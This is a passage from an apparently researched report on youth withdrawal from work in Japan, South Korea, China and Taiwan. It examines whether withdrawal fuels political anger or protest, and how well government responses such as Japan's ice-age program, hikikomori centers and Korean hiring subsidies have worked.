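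The party also appeals to people who started work in the employment ice age. China Daily, a state newspaper, relayed an analysis by Nikkei Asia that found significant support for Sanseito among voters in their forties and fifties. This is the closest thing to evidence that a cohort harmed by weak hiring stayed angry and expressed that anger twenty years later, but it is weak because it describes a whole age group. Most people in that group have jobs, only some ever had trouble finding one, and they may have other reasons for disliking the LDP.

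Two other findings make Sanseito's vote look less like a sudden outburst. A survey conducted from February to July 2025 and reported by The Japan Times showed many people moving to Sanseito from the Democratic Party for the People, a moderate opposition party, so they were already voting. Yamaneko, a Japanese research firm, judged from its own 2025 survey that at least two-thirds of Sanseito's voters were ordinary people, and that only about 3% of all respondents were strongly committed to the party's ideology. Sanseito's vote later fell, which also suggests that its voters were loosely attached to it. By then the LDP had a nationalist leader, Sanae Takaichi, who may have drawn some of them away.

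There seems to be no study of whether or how withdrawn Japanese people vote, and existing election surveys could not easily be used to find out because they would include so few of them. *第27回参議院議員通常選挙全国意識調査* (松本 and 前田, 2026) analyzes a postal survey sent to 3,150 voters after the 2025 election, which covered reasons for not voting. If 2% of the sample were hikikomori, about 63 would have received the questionnaire and fewer would have returned it.

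A few members of the ice-age generation did express anger in public. In 2007 Tomohiro Akagi, a 31-year-old in casual work, published an essay in a national magazine with a title that named war as his hope. He argued that only an upheaval on that scale could reshuffle the ranks of Japanese society. Intellectuals debated the essay, but it started no movement. In July 2022 Tetsuya Yamagami, aged 41 and recently out of a factory job, shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. This was political violence, but Yamagami's stated grievance was against a church that had taken his mother's money, and nobody followed him.

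### South Korea: young men, young women and the court attack

In South Korea, the division between young men and young women stands out. The Asia Business Daily's *Exit Polls Show Lee Jaemyung's Landslide* gives exit poll results from 80,146 voters in the June 2025 presidential election. Kim Do-yoon's *Young men lean conservative, young women progressive* (2026) reports the exit poll for the local elections a year later. The table combines votes for the People Power Party, the main conservative party, and the smaller Reform Party, whose 2025 candidate had once led the People Power Party.

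| Voters | Conservative vote, 2025 | Conservative vote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 30 | 74.1% | 59.0% |
| Women under 30 | 35.6% | 27.9% |
| Men in their thirties | 60.3% | 54.9% |
| Women in their thirties | 40.5% | 33.8% |

The gap between men and women among the youngest voters was 38.5 points in 2025 and 31.1 points in 2026. These figures are hard to compare because the first comes from a presidential election and the second from local ones, where a popular mayor can draw votes that the party would not. In Seoul, 75.3% of men in their twenties voted for Oh Se-hoon, the conservative who won the mayoralty. But the gap is well established. In a poll covered by the South China Morning Post's *Young South Korean men and women deeply divided on politics, survey shows*, people in their twenties had the widest ideological gap between the sexes of any age group.

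Economic explanations of the gap focus more on competition for jobs than on withdrawal from work. The political economist Soohyun Christine Lee argues, in work summarized in King's College London's *Economic insecurity fuelling 'shift to the right' among young men* (2024), that young men feel they are competing fiercely for secure jobs and see women as rivals, so policies to help women look like discrimination. Because many still believe that a husband should support a family, men without secure jobs also feel unable to marry. Lee names the growing number of NEETs as one cause of this insecurity. Kim and Park take a similar approach in *Economic Frustration and Resistance to Gender Equality among Young Korean Men*, and find that young men supported gender-equality policies less than other groups did in a 2019 survey. Global Voices' *Are 'hyper-meritocracy' and feminist backlash driving South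 Korean young men* (2026) adds an intense belief in merit to the possible causes.

A man who is angry that a quota might keep him from getting a job still wants the job. By this account, the rightward vote comes from people who are competing for work, and they see the rising number of NEETs as a warning of what failure would look like. Young women face the same split between secure and insecure jobs but mostly vote the other way, so economic pressure alone is not enough to produce a right-wing vote.

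Exit polls do not record whether voters are resting. If 7% of men in their twenties were resting, voted at the same rate as other men, and all chose a conservative in 2025, the conservative share among the remaining men in their twenties would still have been about 72%. The gap between men and women would therefore remain however the withdrawn voted.

The best available survey of extreme views comes closer to capturing the views of people who have withdrawn from work, but it groups them with other people. *수면위로떠오른극우* (Hankook Research and Yonsei University, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults conducted in March 2025. It classed respondents as far right if they agreed with all seven statements in a set, including that the country needs a strong leader, that radical means may be necessary to break up the present system, and that the country should take a hard line on North Korea.

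| Group | Share classed as far right |
|---|---|
| All adults | 21% |
| Men aged 18–29 | 33% |
| Women aged 18–29 | 22% |
| Jobless or retired people | 26% |
| Students | 27% |
| Sales and service workers | 33% |
| Office, managerial and professional workers | 13% |

The survey counted jobless and retired people together, and they scored a little above average. Among people aged 70 or over, 29% were classed as far right. The combined category doesn't separate out young jobless people, so their figure could be higher or lower than 26%. Sales and service workers, who have jobs, scored highest of all the occupational groups. Only about 75 respondents can have been men under 30, so the 33% figure for that group is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Only 3.5% of the people the firm invited completed the survey.

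The researchers also tested whether isolation was linked to far-right views. Among people in their thirties, those with more close friends and relatives were less likely to hold such views. Among people under 30 there was no clear pattern, and time spent online made no clear difference at any age. In the far-right group, 77% agreed that people like them had no influence on the government, compared with 60% of other respondents. That belief could lead a person to stay at home or to storm a courthouse.

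Withdrawal from work led some people to violence in Seoul on January 19, 2025. Early that morning, the Seoul Western District Court approved the continued detention of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared martial law the previous month, and a crowd of his supporters broke in, some through a window. Police arrested 90 people over the attack and related disturbances, 46 of them in their twenties and thirties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 90 People in 'Seobu District Court and Constitutional Court Attacks'*. People of those ages make up roughly three in ten adults. The Korea Times reported that the number of young people arrested surprised observers because people in their sixties and seventies had long dominated conservative rallies.

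Prosecutors eventually indicted 128 people, and the Supreme Court had confirmed 18 convictions by April 2026 (The Korea Times, *Korea's Supreme Court seeks damages against pro-Yoon courthouse rioters*, 2026). The heaviest sentence in the first mass verdict was five years, for a 19-year-old who had climbed in through a broken window, assaulted a police officer and tried to start a fire (The Korea Times, *49 January courthouse rioters found guilty*, 2025).

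This is the clearest case of political violence by young people in the four places, and the prediction of stored anger depends on whether those involved had withdrawn from work. The police figures give ages and charges but no occupations. About 5% of South Koreans in their twenties and thirties are resting, so if withdrawal made no difference, two or three of the 46 would have been resting. Six or more would occur by chance only about one time in 38, which would be moderate evidence that withdrawn people were over-represented. The courts hold details about every defendant, so a researcher could make this comparison.

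The politician Cho Kuk blames the economic conditions of young men for their move to the far right. But an article he shared reported that young people in Seoul are more likely to hold far-right views if they come from a higher economic class, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cho Kuk Continues to Raise Concerns Over Far-Right Shift*. The Hankook survey also found more far-right views at both ends of the income scale, with 30% among the poorest households and 27% among the richest. *Martial Law and Changing Korean Society* reports that the crisis brought forward not only the far right but also women in their twenties and thirties, who were prominent in the peaceful rallies for Yoon's removal. These women belong to the same generation as the young men on the far right and face the same job market.

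### China: protests without the withdrawn

On November 24, 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed at least ten people, and many people in China believed that pandemic barriers had trapped the victims. Over the next few days, crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on dozens of campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Youth unemployment had reached 19.9% that July, but the protesters' demands were about lockdowns, mass testing and free expression, and a few people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. The government dropped most of its pandemic controls within weeks, and police detained some of the protesters.

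The protests show that some young Chinese people were willing to speak out despite the risk in the same years that others were talking about lying flat, but they do not show that the two groups overlapped. Students and young professionals in large cities seem to have made up most of the crowds. They had campuses and neighborhoods where they could gather, and they opposed a rule that the government could cancel overnight, which it could not do with involution (intense competition at school and work).

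Counts of labor unrest also rose as youth unemployment did. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that logged strikes until it closed in 2025, recorded 830 in 2022, 1,794 in 2023 and 1,509 in 2024. Freedom House's Washington-based China Dissent Monitor logged 937 acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. Workers led 41% of them and homeowners 28%. These counts include only events that were posted online and recorded before the posts disappeared, so a rise may partly reflect better searching.

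Most of the strikes were over unpaid wages, and most of the homeowners were angry about unfinished flats. A graduate at home without a job has no employer to strike against and usually owns no flat. Graduates who withdraw from work in this way therefore lack the grievances Chinese people most often protest over, as well as the colleagues they would protest with.

Opinion data on the question are poor. Surveys that ask Chinese people directly usually find that about 90% support the Communist Party. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used a list experiment and found support between 50% and 70%. In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and researchers compare people whose list includes the sensitive statement with people whose list does not. If jobless graduates hide their opinions more or less than others do, comparing the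 two groups' answers could mislead in either direction.

No published survey seems to link individual graduates' joblessness to their trust in the government. The China Family Panel Studies, a large academic survey that returns to the same households, covers both work and trust in local officials, so researchers could use it to check whether trust falls when a graduate is out of work for a year. Whyte's surveys suggest that more Chinese adults now blame the system for poverty, which gives them a reason to protest. But Shan and Chua found that younger Chinese put more weight on their own ability than on help from the state, and someone who expects nothing from officials has little to gain by petitioning them.

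### Taiwan and Hong Kong: where young people protested

Protests broke out in Taiwan in 2014 and Hong Kong in 2019, so a bad job market and unaffordable housing do not lead only to retreat. Young Taiwanese called their low pay "22K", after the NT$22,000 monthly wage in the jobs for new graduates that the government subsidized from 2009. In Hong Kong, a typical home cost about 21 times a typical household's yearly income, among the highest ratios in the world.

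On March 18, 2014, Taiwanese students broke into the parliament and occupied it for 24 days to stop a trade agreement with China. They feared it would lead to job losses and give Beijing influence over the island. The legislature never ratified the agreement. A little over half of the people surveyed at the sit-in outside the building were students.

Hong Kong's protests began against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and they grew into demands for an inquiry into the police and for free elections. Police arrested more than 10,000 people, about 40% of them students. The communication scholar Francis Lee and colleagues surveyed crowds throughout the summer of 2019. Most participants were young and had been to university, about half called themselves middle class, and far more said they came because of the bill and police conduct than for economic reasons. General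 unemployment was low, at about 2.9%.

The effort formula helps to explain why similar pressures had such different results, because protest is also an effort with a chance of success, a prize and a cost. In both places crowds could hope to stop a specific decision due on a known date, whereas no single parliamentary vote could give young people in Japan or Korea secure jobs. Protest is also easier to organise among students, who see one another every day, than among people who have withdrawn. The threat from Beijing brought the crowds out, though economic frustration may have made them larger.

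After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, street protest all but ended, and more than 150,000 people have since moved to Britain under a visa scheme for Hong Kongers. People may likewise withdraw from work after protest fails, as well as instead of protesting, so a country could be calm because its people have learned that protest is ineffective.

### Education without suitable work

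Protest across many countries seems to depend on whether educated people can use their education. The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor studied this after the Arab Spring. In Egypt and Tunisia, the average adult had about three years of schooling in 1980 and about seven in 2010, but jobs that rewarded schooling had not grown as fast.

In *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2014), Campante and Chor used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries whether they have joined demonstrations, boycotts and similar actions, or might do so. They predicted each person's income from schooling, age, sex and other characteristics, then compared people who earned less than predicted with people who earned more. People with more schooling tended to protest more, especially if they earned less than predicted. Across countries, leaders changed more often where education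 was rising and the economy was weak.

Campante and Chor explain the link between low earnings and political activity by the value of time. A graduate whose skills earn little at work gives up less by using them in politics. By this reasoning, withdrawal from work should bring unrest, because a person who has stopped working gives up no earnings by going to a rally. China, with twelve million graduates a year, and South Korea would both seem to be at risk. But most low earners in the survey still had jobs, classes or colleagues, so the result applies better to a graduate working as a courier than to someone who no longer leaves his room. It is also a correlation, and angry people may have earned less because they were difficult employees.

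### Robots and votes

Studies of industrial robots come closest to showing what automation does to politics. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) estimated individual voters' exposure to robots in 13 western European countries, based on the jobs that similar people used to hold. They found that more exposed voters were more likely to vote for the radical right. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American local labor markets and found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 where firms had installed more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if firms had adopted fewer robots before the election.

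The effect need not have been large. Trump won the three states by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, so he would have lost all three if four voters in every thousand had switched sides. A small shift in behavior decided the presidency because the election was close, and the same shift would not have changed the result of a lopsided one. A forecaster should therefore expect the political consequences of automation to depend heavily on how evenly a country is divided.

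The robot studies also don't show which people in an affected town changed their votes. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed workers in European household panels and found that those who turned to right-wing populists mainly still had routine jobs and felt their standing slipping. Workers who had lost such jobs did not turn to populists in the same way, so protest voting appears to be more common among workers who fear decline than among those who have already lost their jobs.

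Studies of people out of work find something similar. In Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed, subscriptions to the workers' political newspaper fell by about 60%. In Germany, Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff (2017) followed people over many years and found that unemployment in early adulthood lowered their interest in politics for a long time, while unemployment later in life did not. Both findings support the drain prediction for individuals, but the studies covered people who had lost jobs or could not find them, not people in seclusion or people who had stopped looking by choice.

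People who withdraw from work can become less political while their country becomes less stable. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 20 have withdrawn in a good year. If none of them protest and 2% of the others do, about 20 people protest. In a bad year, 50 have withdrawn and the others, now worried, protest at a rate of 4%, so 38 people protest. Protest nearly doubles as withdrawal rises, even though nobody who has withdrawn takes part.

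Germany at the end of the Weimar Republic is the extreme case. About six million people were out of work in early 1932. The Nazis, who went on to end German democracy, owed their rise to this mass unemployment, but the unemployed were not their main supporters. Gary King and colleagues found in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008) that the unemployed leaned toward the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among the working poor, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people who had lost income but still had work.

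## Policy records and program evaluations: how governments responded

In March 2026 CEIAS sorted the region's governments by how they respond to youth withdrawal. In its account, the Chinese government treats withdrawal as a moral failing and tries to shame young people back to work. The Japanese government accepts it as part of a society that has stopped growing, and manages the extreme cases. South Koreans debate its causes openly, but their governments deliver only partial remedies.

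This scheme rests mostly on how officials talk. A better test is what they did, whom they reached and whether anyone checked the results. Most programs have only enrollment figures. Some also have a job-finding rate, but some participants would have found work anyway. Only a comparison with similar people outside the program can show what difference the program made, and such comparisons are very rare here.

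### China: condemnation and censorship

Chinese officials moralized about lying flat. In May 2021, a month after Luo Huazhong's post, Nanfang Daily, the Communist Party newspaper of Guangdong province, called it shameful. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told platforms to restrict new posts about it, according to a directive obtained by The New York Times. Another directive required online shops to stop selling clothes and phone cases with the slogan.

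In an essay that October for the Party journal Qiushi, Xi Jinping wrote of keeping the routes to upward mobility open to avoid involution and lying flat. Xi thus links the problem to blocked opportunity, whereas CEIAS argues that the Chinese state attributes it to young people's values.

After targeting the slogan, the regulator turned to the mood behind it in December 2023, adding pessimism to the targets of its long-running Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaign (Fortune, 2023). Between 2021 and 2022, the campaign had shut 10,500 websites and 1.35 billion accounts and deleted 76 million messages. These totals also cover fan clubs and many other targets, so they don't show how many posts about lying flat were removed.

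On September 22, 2025, China's internet regulator began a two-month campaign against "negative emotions". It targeted group antagonism, fear and anxiety, online violence, and excessive pessimism, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. In its notice, the regulator named the idea that "hard work is useless", according to The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*. Index on Censorship reported that censors acted against three high-profile influencers, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* reported bans on video bloggers who promoted a frugal, unambitious life.

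A widely shared list of flagged topics included both mockery of "bizarre bosses" and workplace complaints about "unambitious young people", according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). This suggests that withdrawal was one concern among several. Officials seem to have wanted fewer quarrels of any kind, since they would have left the complaints about young people alone if they had only wanted to shame the unambitious.

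The harshest official language came in April 2026. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, accused foreign organizations of paying for videos that tell young people effort is futile, as Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Foreign forces pushing 'lying flat' credo aim to sabotage 'future of China'*. The ministry did not name the organizations. Many social media users responded with jokes, including one who wrote that "it was the CIA all along" that had caused their exhaustion, according to Liang (2026) in *How 'lying flat' went from a niche subculture to mainstream phenomenon*.

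There is no sign that any of this put people back to work. Liang found the term spreading to successful professionals, middle-aged entrepreneurs and cautious officials. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*, published in September 2026, judged that the effort was failing, and ThinkChina's *Chinese youths trade ambition for simple pleasures* described the same mood a month later. These are observers' impressions, and the mood might have spread further without the campaigns. It has also become harder to measure. A study that counts words on Weibo, as Cui and colleagues did, would find less lying flat after a purge even if nobody had changed their behavior. The government also paused its youth unemployment figures for five months in 2023.

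Censorship might even deepen isolation. Rocca's interviewees got a sense of company from online discussion, and the Seoul data suggest that lacking company does more harm than staying at home. Nobody has tested whether people became lonelier after a forum closed.

### Chinese jobs policy and the rulings on AI

The Chinese state also tried to get young people hired, which CEIAS's summary leaves out. Under a State Council notice of July 2025, an employer can claim up to 1,500 yuan for hiring an unemployed recent graduate or a registered jobless person aged 16 to 24. That is about a quarter of a typical graduate's first monthly salary, so it is unlikely to persuade a firm that did not already want the recruit.

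State employers have opened more posts too, but the number of candidates has grown faster. The central civil service offered about 28,500 posts for its 2018 intake and 38,100 for its 2026 intake. Over the same period, the number of people who qualified to sit the exam rose from 1.66 million to about 3.7 million, partly because the government raised the age limit for 2026. The number of candidates per post rose from 58 to 97. Secure jobs drew people into the competition, as the effort model would predict, but the state can employ only a small share of them.

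Chinese courts and arbitrators have limited what employers can do to workers whom AI replaces. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the leading case. Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 to check the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When AI models took over the work, the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan, more than twelve months of the old salary.

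The case depended on a clause in China's Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that replacing a worker with AI did not qualify, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. According to Fortune (2026), the court said in a separate statement about the case that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss workers or cut their pay because of technological progress. A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar conclusion in a case about a map data collector, which the city published in December 2025. The panel reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI to compete and could not pass the risk on to staff.

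Officials published both rulings as "typical" cases, which guide other courts and panels but do not bind them. The rulings make it more expensive to replace someone who already has a job. They don't help graduates who have never been hired, and could make things worse for them, because a Chinese company that wants to avoid a case like Zhou's could leave junior posts empty, much as Japanese firms cut recruitment in the 1990s. There is no data yet on whether any have done so.

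### Japan's program for the ice-age generation

The Japanese government's plan of June 2019, *就職氷河期世代支援プログラム*, set a target of 300,000 more regular employees from the ice-age generation within three years. It covered about a million people. At least half were in insecure work against their wishes, and the rest were mainly long-term jobless or cut off from society. The plan does not fit CEIAS's description of Japan as a state that lowers its expectations of the withdrawn and does not try to mobilize them.

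The government tracked the target using labor force survey data on everyone of roughly the right age, whether or not they had used the program. It later extended the effort to five years. In December 2024, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published the results for the first four years in *就職氷河期世代の就業等の動向と支援の今後の方向性について*, which compares them with results for neighboring age groups.

| Age in 2023 | Change in regular employees, 2019 to 2023 | Change in company officers | Total |
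|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 0 | +110,000 | +110,000 |
| 40–49 (core of the ice-age generation) | +80,000 | +130,000 | +210,000 |
| 50–59 | −290,000 | +110,000 | −180,000 |

The number of regular employees rose by 80,000, about a quarter of the target, over four years instead of the planned three. The government's figure of 210,000 also counts company officers, who were not in the original target. But the age groups on either side gained nearly as many officers, so most of the increase in officers probably came from promotions as people aged.

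The program may explain part of the gain of 80,000 regular employees, since the younger group had no gain. The labor shortage may also have contributed, and the pandemic affected each age group differently. The gain is small for a group of 17 million people, and the Cabinet Secretariat had cautioned in 2022 that these estimates, from a survey of about 40,000 households, have a wide margin of error.

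The closest measure of youth withdrawal is the number of people in this generation who were out of the labor force and neither studying nor keeping house. It rose from 410,000 to 430,000. The rise is too small to mean much, but a program that had brought many of them back should have reduced the number. Most of the improvement came from a drop of 90,000 in unwanted insecure jobs and a drop of 300,000 in people out of the labor force for other reasons, such as keeping house.

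The program's own records show 522,749 public job center placements of this generation in regular jobs between April 2020 and October 2024, more than six times the net gain over the four years. Both numbers can be right, because placements include moves from one regular job to another and do not subtract losses of regular jobs. Even simple counts can be unreliable. Two Cabinet Secretariat documents from the same month give 18,475 and 10,482 as the number of people whom one regional grant helped back into social life.

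The Cabinet Secretariat also reviewed the program measure by measure in *就職氷河期世代支援策の実績とＰＤＣＡサイクルの取組状況について* (2024).

| Measure | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private contractors paid by results in areas with many insecure workers | Not given | 12.6%, 15.7% and 9.5% in permanent jobs in fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| Short courses leading to a qualification | 4,162 started | 32.7% of those who finished found work |
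| Subsidized trial employment | 4,539 finished | 3,187 (70%) stayed on in lasting jobs |
| Youth support stations, open to people up to 49 | Not given | 71.7% moved into work or a similar outcome in fiscal 2023 |
| Training for ship crews | About 3 ice-age entrants a year | None given |

The rates mostly reflect who was in each scheme, so they are not good evidence that trial employment works and private contractors do not. A trial worker has already found an employer willing to take them, while the contractors worked with people in unstable jobs or none, in places where that was common. The government ended the contracts after missing its target every year. It explained that contractors could not find enough openings that people wanted, and that more participants ended up in insecure jobs than in regular ones. This is at least some evidence against the idea that such people lack only motivation.

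In April 2026 the government replaced the program. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *「新たな就職氷河期世代等支援プログラム」KPI* (2026) lists outcomes such as the share of the generation in regular jobs (71.2% in 2025) and the share neither working nor looking, studying or keeping house (2.7%), but sets no targets for them. It does set targets for individual schemes, but of the five job-finding and job-retention rates with both a target and a recent result, four have a target below what the scheme had already achieved. The targets for isolated people are numbers of services and participants, such as 7,000 people in work experience, meeting places or similar activities by March 2027. The new targets will be much easier to meet than the result the government promised in 2019, which it missed.

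### Help for recluses and their parents

Japan has the region's oldest network of services for people in seclusion. Every prefecture and large city had a hikikomori support center by fiscal 2018, and since 2022 the health ministry has paid for smaller municipalities to open their own. The number of municipalities taking part rose to 340 in fiscal 2025, and the government wants 430 of about 1,700 to take part by fiscal 2028. More than 80% of municipalities say they accept such cases at some office, but the research firm 工業市場研究所, which studied them for the ministry, noted that nobody knew what support they gave.

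Japan's health ministry (MHLW) counted about 225,000 consultations with 38,537 people in fiscal 2023. That is under 3% of the estimated 1.46 million hikikomori. The share of hikikomori who consulted is lower, because many of the people counted are parents and some were counted more than once after using several offices.

The centers do little to steer people toward work. They made about 10,600 referrals to other services that year, and only 359 (3%) were to public job centers or employers. Another 7% were to youth support stations, which prepare people for work. Most of the rest were to welfare offices, health services and charities. This is sensible for someone who has not left the house in years, but it means the centers' success would show up first as less isolation, which the ministry's figures do not measure.

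The best record of what happens to clients is *ひきこもり地域支援センター開設から１０年の相談ケースの傾向と支援課題*, in which Nakamura (中村), who works at a center in Miyagi prefecture, reviews the 263 cases it accepted in ten years. At the first visit, the seclusion had already lasted 7.2 years on average, and the recluse came in only 17% of cases. Of the 192 closed cases, 78% involved help for the family alone. In about half of the cases where the recluse eventually came, the center was already working with the family. Nakamura takes this as confirmation that early family support helps. Early support may help, but families who persist may also be those whose children were closer to coming out, and the review gives no figures on work.

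Family training is the only approach here that researchers have tested in a randomized trial. However, when the OECD calls a five-day course for parents at Kyushu University Hospital effective, it relies on a trial without a comparison group, reported in *Development of 5-day hikikomori intervention program for family members*. Twenty-one parents attended five weekly two-hour sessions, with six monthly follow-ups. They learned to listen without judging and practiced through role-play. Afterwards they rated their own skills higher and reported some improvements in their children's behavior, including more social contact. But parents who have put time into a course may be inclined to see improvement, and some recluses get better anyway.

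The OECD mentions that the pandemic cut short a later program, but does not give the results. *3-day intervention program for family members of hikikomori sufferers* (Kubo, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned parents to a shorter course plus the usual support or to the usual support alone. The researchers had recruited 29 of a planned 80 parents when they stopped. The children were in their mid-thirties on average and had been secluded for about ten years or more.

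The main outcome was how well parents thought they would handle a described case, scored from 0 to 40. Two months after the course, the trained parents' average had fallen from 28.1 to 27.2, while the other group's had risen from 22.7 to 26.0. Neither change was statistically significant. Parents in the trained group also reported more aggression from their children, though no serious violence. Two of the 12 trained families and one of the 13 others reported a change in the recluse's behavior, such as seeking support.

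The result on aggression may be due to chance. The researchers scored ten kinds of problem behavior at three later dates in two groups, and if they tested each of those sixty changes separately, about three would look significant by chance. Still, a parent who has left a son alone for ten years and suddenly starts inviting him out might well provoke him, and Kubo and colleagues concluded that the course needed revising to make such approaches safer. The trial is too small to show that the training fails, but it does remove the main reason for calling it effective.

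Yokoyama, Furuhashi and colleagues wrote in *An examination of the potential benefits of expert guided physical activity* (2023) that research on treating hikikomori lags far behind research on describing it. Their own study covered two students.

Japan's law on loneliness and isolation came into force in 2024. It set up a national headquarters under the prime minister and asks, but does not require, local governments to form councils that coordinate help. The government also merged its regional grant for the ice-age generation into a new grant under the loneliness policy. No evaluation of the law's effects seems to exist. A 2024 government survey, which can serve as a baseline for later ones, found that 8.5% of people in their forties and 11.0% of those in their fifties had nobody to turn to when in trouble.

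### South Korea: many programs, few places

South Korea fits CEIAS's description best. Officials discuss reclusive youth openly, and national and local governments have tried many remedies, most tiny compared with the problem. Official surveys put the number of isolated or reclusive young adults at 540,000 nationwide and about 130,000 in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Fake office in Seoul helps reclusive youth fight social isolation* (2026).

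The city set up a mock office for recluses and other young people out of work. It has no sales targets or performance reviews, and is meant to restore a daily routine and some company. The design is consistent with the wellbeing research because it provides the structure and social contact of a job without the competition. Results are not yet available.

In 2023 Seoul's main program for recluses had 502 places, fewer than one for every 250 people thought to need help, according to Asia Business Daily's *I stayed home for 6 years*. The translated article gives 1,078 as the number "supported", but the Korean word also means "applied", which fits better. If 1,078 people applied, Seoul turned away more than half of them. If it had chosen participants by lottery and interviewed all the applicants a year later, it would now have the first good evidence on whether such programs work.

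Smaller programs publish less information. The Seoul district of Eunpyeong advertised 30 places on a 12-week course in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eunpyeong-gu Launches Mental Health Project for Isolated and Reclusive Youth*. In a district of Incheon, 56 of 60 people finished a 15-week course for reclusive and discouraged youth under a labor ministry scheme, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon Namdong-gu Youth Challenge Support Project*. The 93% completion rate shows that people valued the course or at least kept coming, which is an achievement for reclusive people, but it does not show how many were working or seeing friends a year later. *Online Social Support Programs for NEET Youth* relies on interviews with 13 participants in a charity's program.

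Since 2023, recluses aged 9 to 24 from households at or below the median income have also been able to claim up to 650,000 won a month from the state. In March 2024 the gender ministry began a pilot that offers adolescents diagnosis, then counseling, then help with learning and family reconciliation, The Korea Times reported.

Far more money goes to getting young people hired. The 2026 budget for youth employment is 2.6 trillion won, equivalent to about 250,000 won for each South Korean aged 19 to 34. Mun describes the main schemes. A job-seeker without enough work history for unemployment insurance can receive 600,000 won a month for up to six months while following an agreed plan. A small or medium-sized firm can receive up to 7.2 million won for hiring someone who has been unemployed for more than four months, and the recruit can receive up to 4.8 million won for staying at least 18 months.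 Public institutions must hire enough young people each year to equal 3% of their regular staff. In 2025 about 85% complied, and they took on some 25,000 people.

Evaluations of these schemes are limited. A 2025 assessment of a youth stipend, summarized by the minor news site djournal.kr, found that recipients relied less on short-term survival jobs than non-recipients and were unemployed for shorter periods. But people who apply for a stipend and get it may be more organized than those who do not, which could explain some of the difference. The share who felt that society supported them rose from 33.9% to 46.7%. Self-esteem scores also rose from 62.0 to 69.9 after counseling, but people tend to seek counseling when they feel worst, so some of them would have recovered without it.

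In September 2025 the government said it would extend youth support to all young people, not only those in special difficulty. CEIAS reads this as an admission that the problem is general. In June 2026 the government promised larger subsidies and cheaper loans to companies that invest and hire young people, and a scheme to connect young people trained in AI with small businesses, according to Herald Business. The Financial News editorial *Incentives for Companies That Hire Young People* (2026) called for a more fundamental solution.

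The Bank of Korea proposed a different approach in August 2026. Its researcher Oh Samil argued that hiring subsidies try to preserve entry-level jobs that AI is quickly replacing, Asia Business Daily reported. Oh proposed that the state subsidize career development instead, by helping companies pay for training and mentoring. In the longer run, Oh suggested reconsidering tax breaks that favor spending on technology over spending on people.

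The argument is reasonable if juniors' routine work is disappearing. A firm that hires a junior for the subsidy has little reason to keep them when it ends, unless they have learned to do something the software cannot. But firms can claim training subsidies, like hiring subsidies, for what they would have done anyway, and large firms, which already train their staff, would be best placed to apply. The OECD's *Policies to increase youth employment in Korea* similarly recommended less direct job creation and more placement and training, so the idea did not depend on AI, but nobody has tested the Bank's version of it.

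These programs might explain some of the fall in the number of resting young people during 2026 simply by changing how people are counted. The labor survey stops counting someone as resting when they join a training course, even if they joined to keep an allowance, and long-term resting fell as the number of people attending schools and cram schools rose. The published figures do not show how many of those people received support, or whether the courses led to jobs.

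### Taiwan

Taiwan's main program is the labor ministry's plan for investing in youth employment, which began in 2019 and is in its second four-year phase. It combines career advice, training and subsidies for people aged 15 to 29. Under its flagship scheme, the ministry pays an employer NT$12,000 a month for up to nine months to train a new recruit. CEIAS also lists housing subsidies, and finds little moralizing in how officials talk about young people.

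The ministry mainly reports how many people it has helped, which measures enrollment. The plan also does not target withdrawal, which Taiwan does not officially count. The "22K" jobs that the government subsidized from 2009 are a warning because critics argued that employers came to treat the subsidized wage as the going rate.

### What the money bought

The costs below are the most that one person, or the employer who hires them, can receive. Dollar amounts are approximate.

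| Payment | Maximum per person | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| China, one-off hiring subsidy | 1,500 yuan | 220 |
| South Korea, job-search allowance | 3.6 million won | 2,500 |
| Taiwan, flagship training subsidy | NT$108,000 | 3,500 |
| South Korea, support for a low-income recluse aged 9 to 24, per year | 7.8 million won | 5,300 |
| South Korea, hiring grant (firm and worker together) | 12 million won | 8,200 |

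Programs cost more per additional job than per participant, because some participants would have found work without help. If a third of the jobs under the South Korean hiring grant exist only because of it, each additional job costs 36 million won, or about $25,000. The one-third share is a guess, and no published evaluation seems to report the actual figure.

Family training is cheap by comparison. Kubo and colleagues' course took one psychiatrist and two psychologists nine hours each, or three to nine staff hours per parent, depending on group size. But its benefit is unproven, and its low cost would not justify it if the trained parents' children became more aggressive. Governments publish no comparable figure for the cost per recluse who starts leaving the house, partly because they do not count these people.

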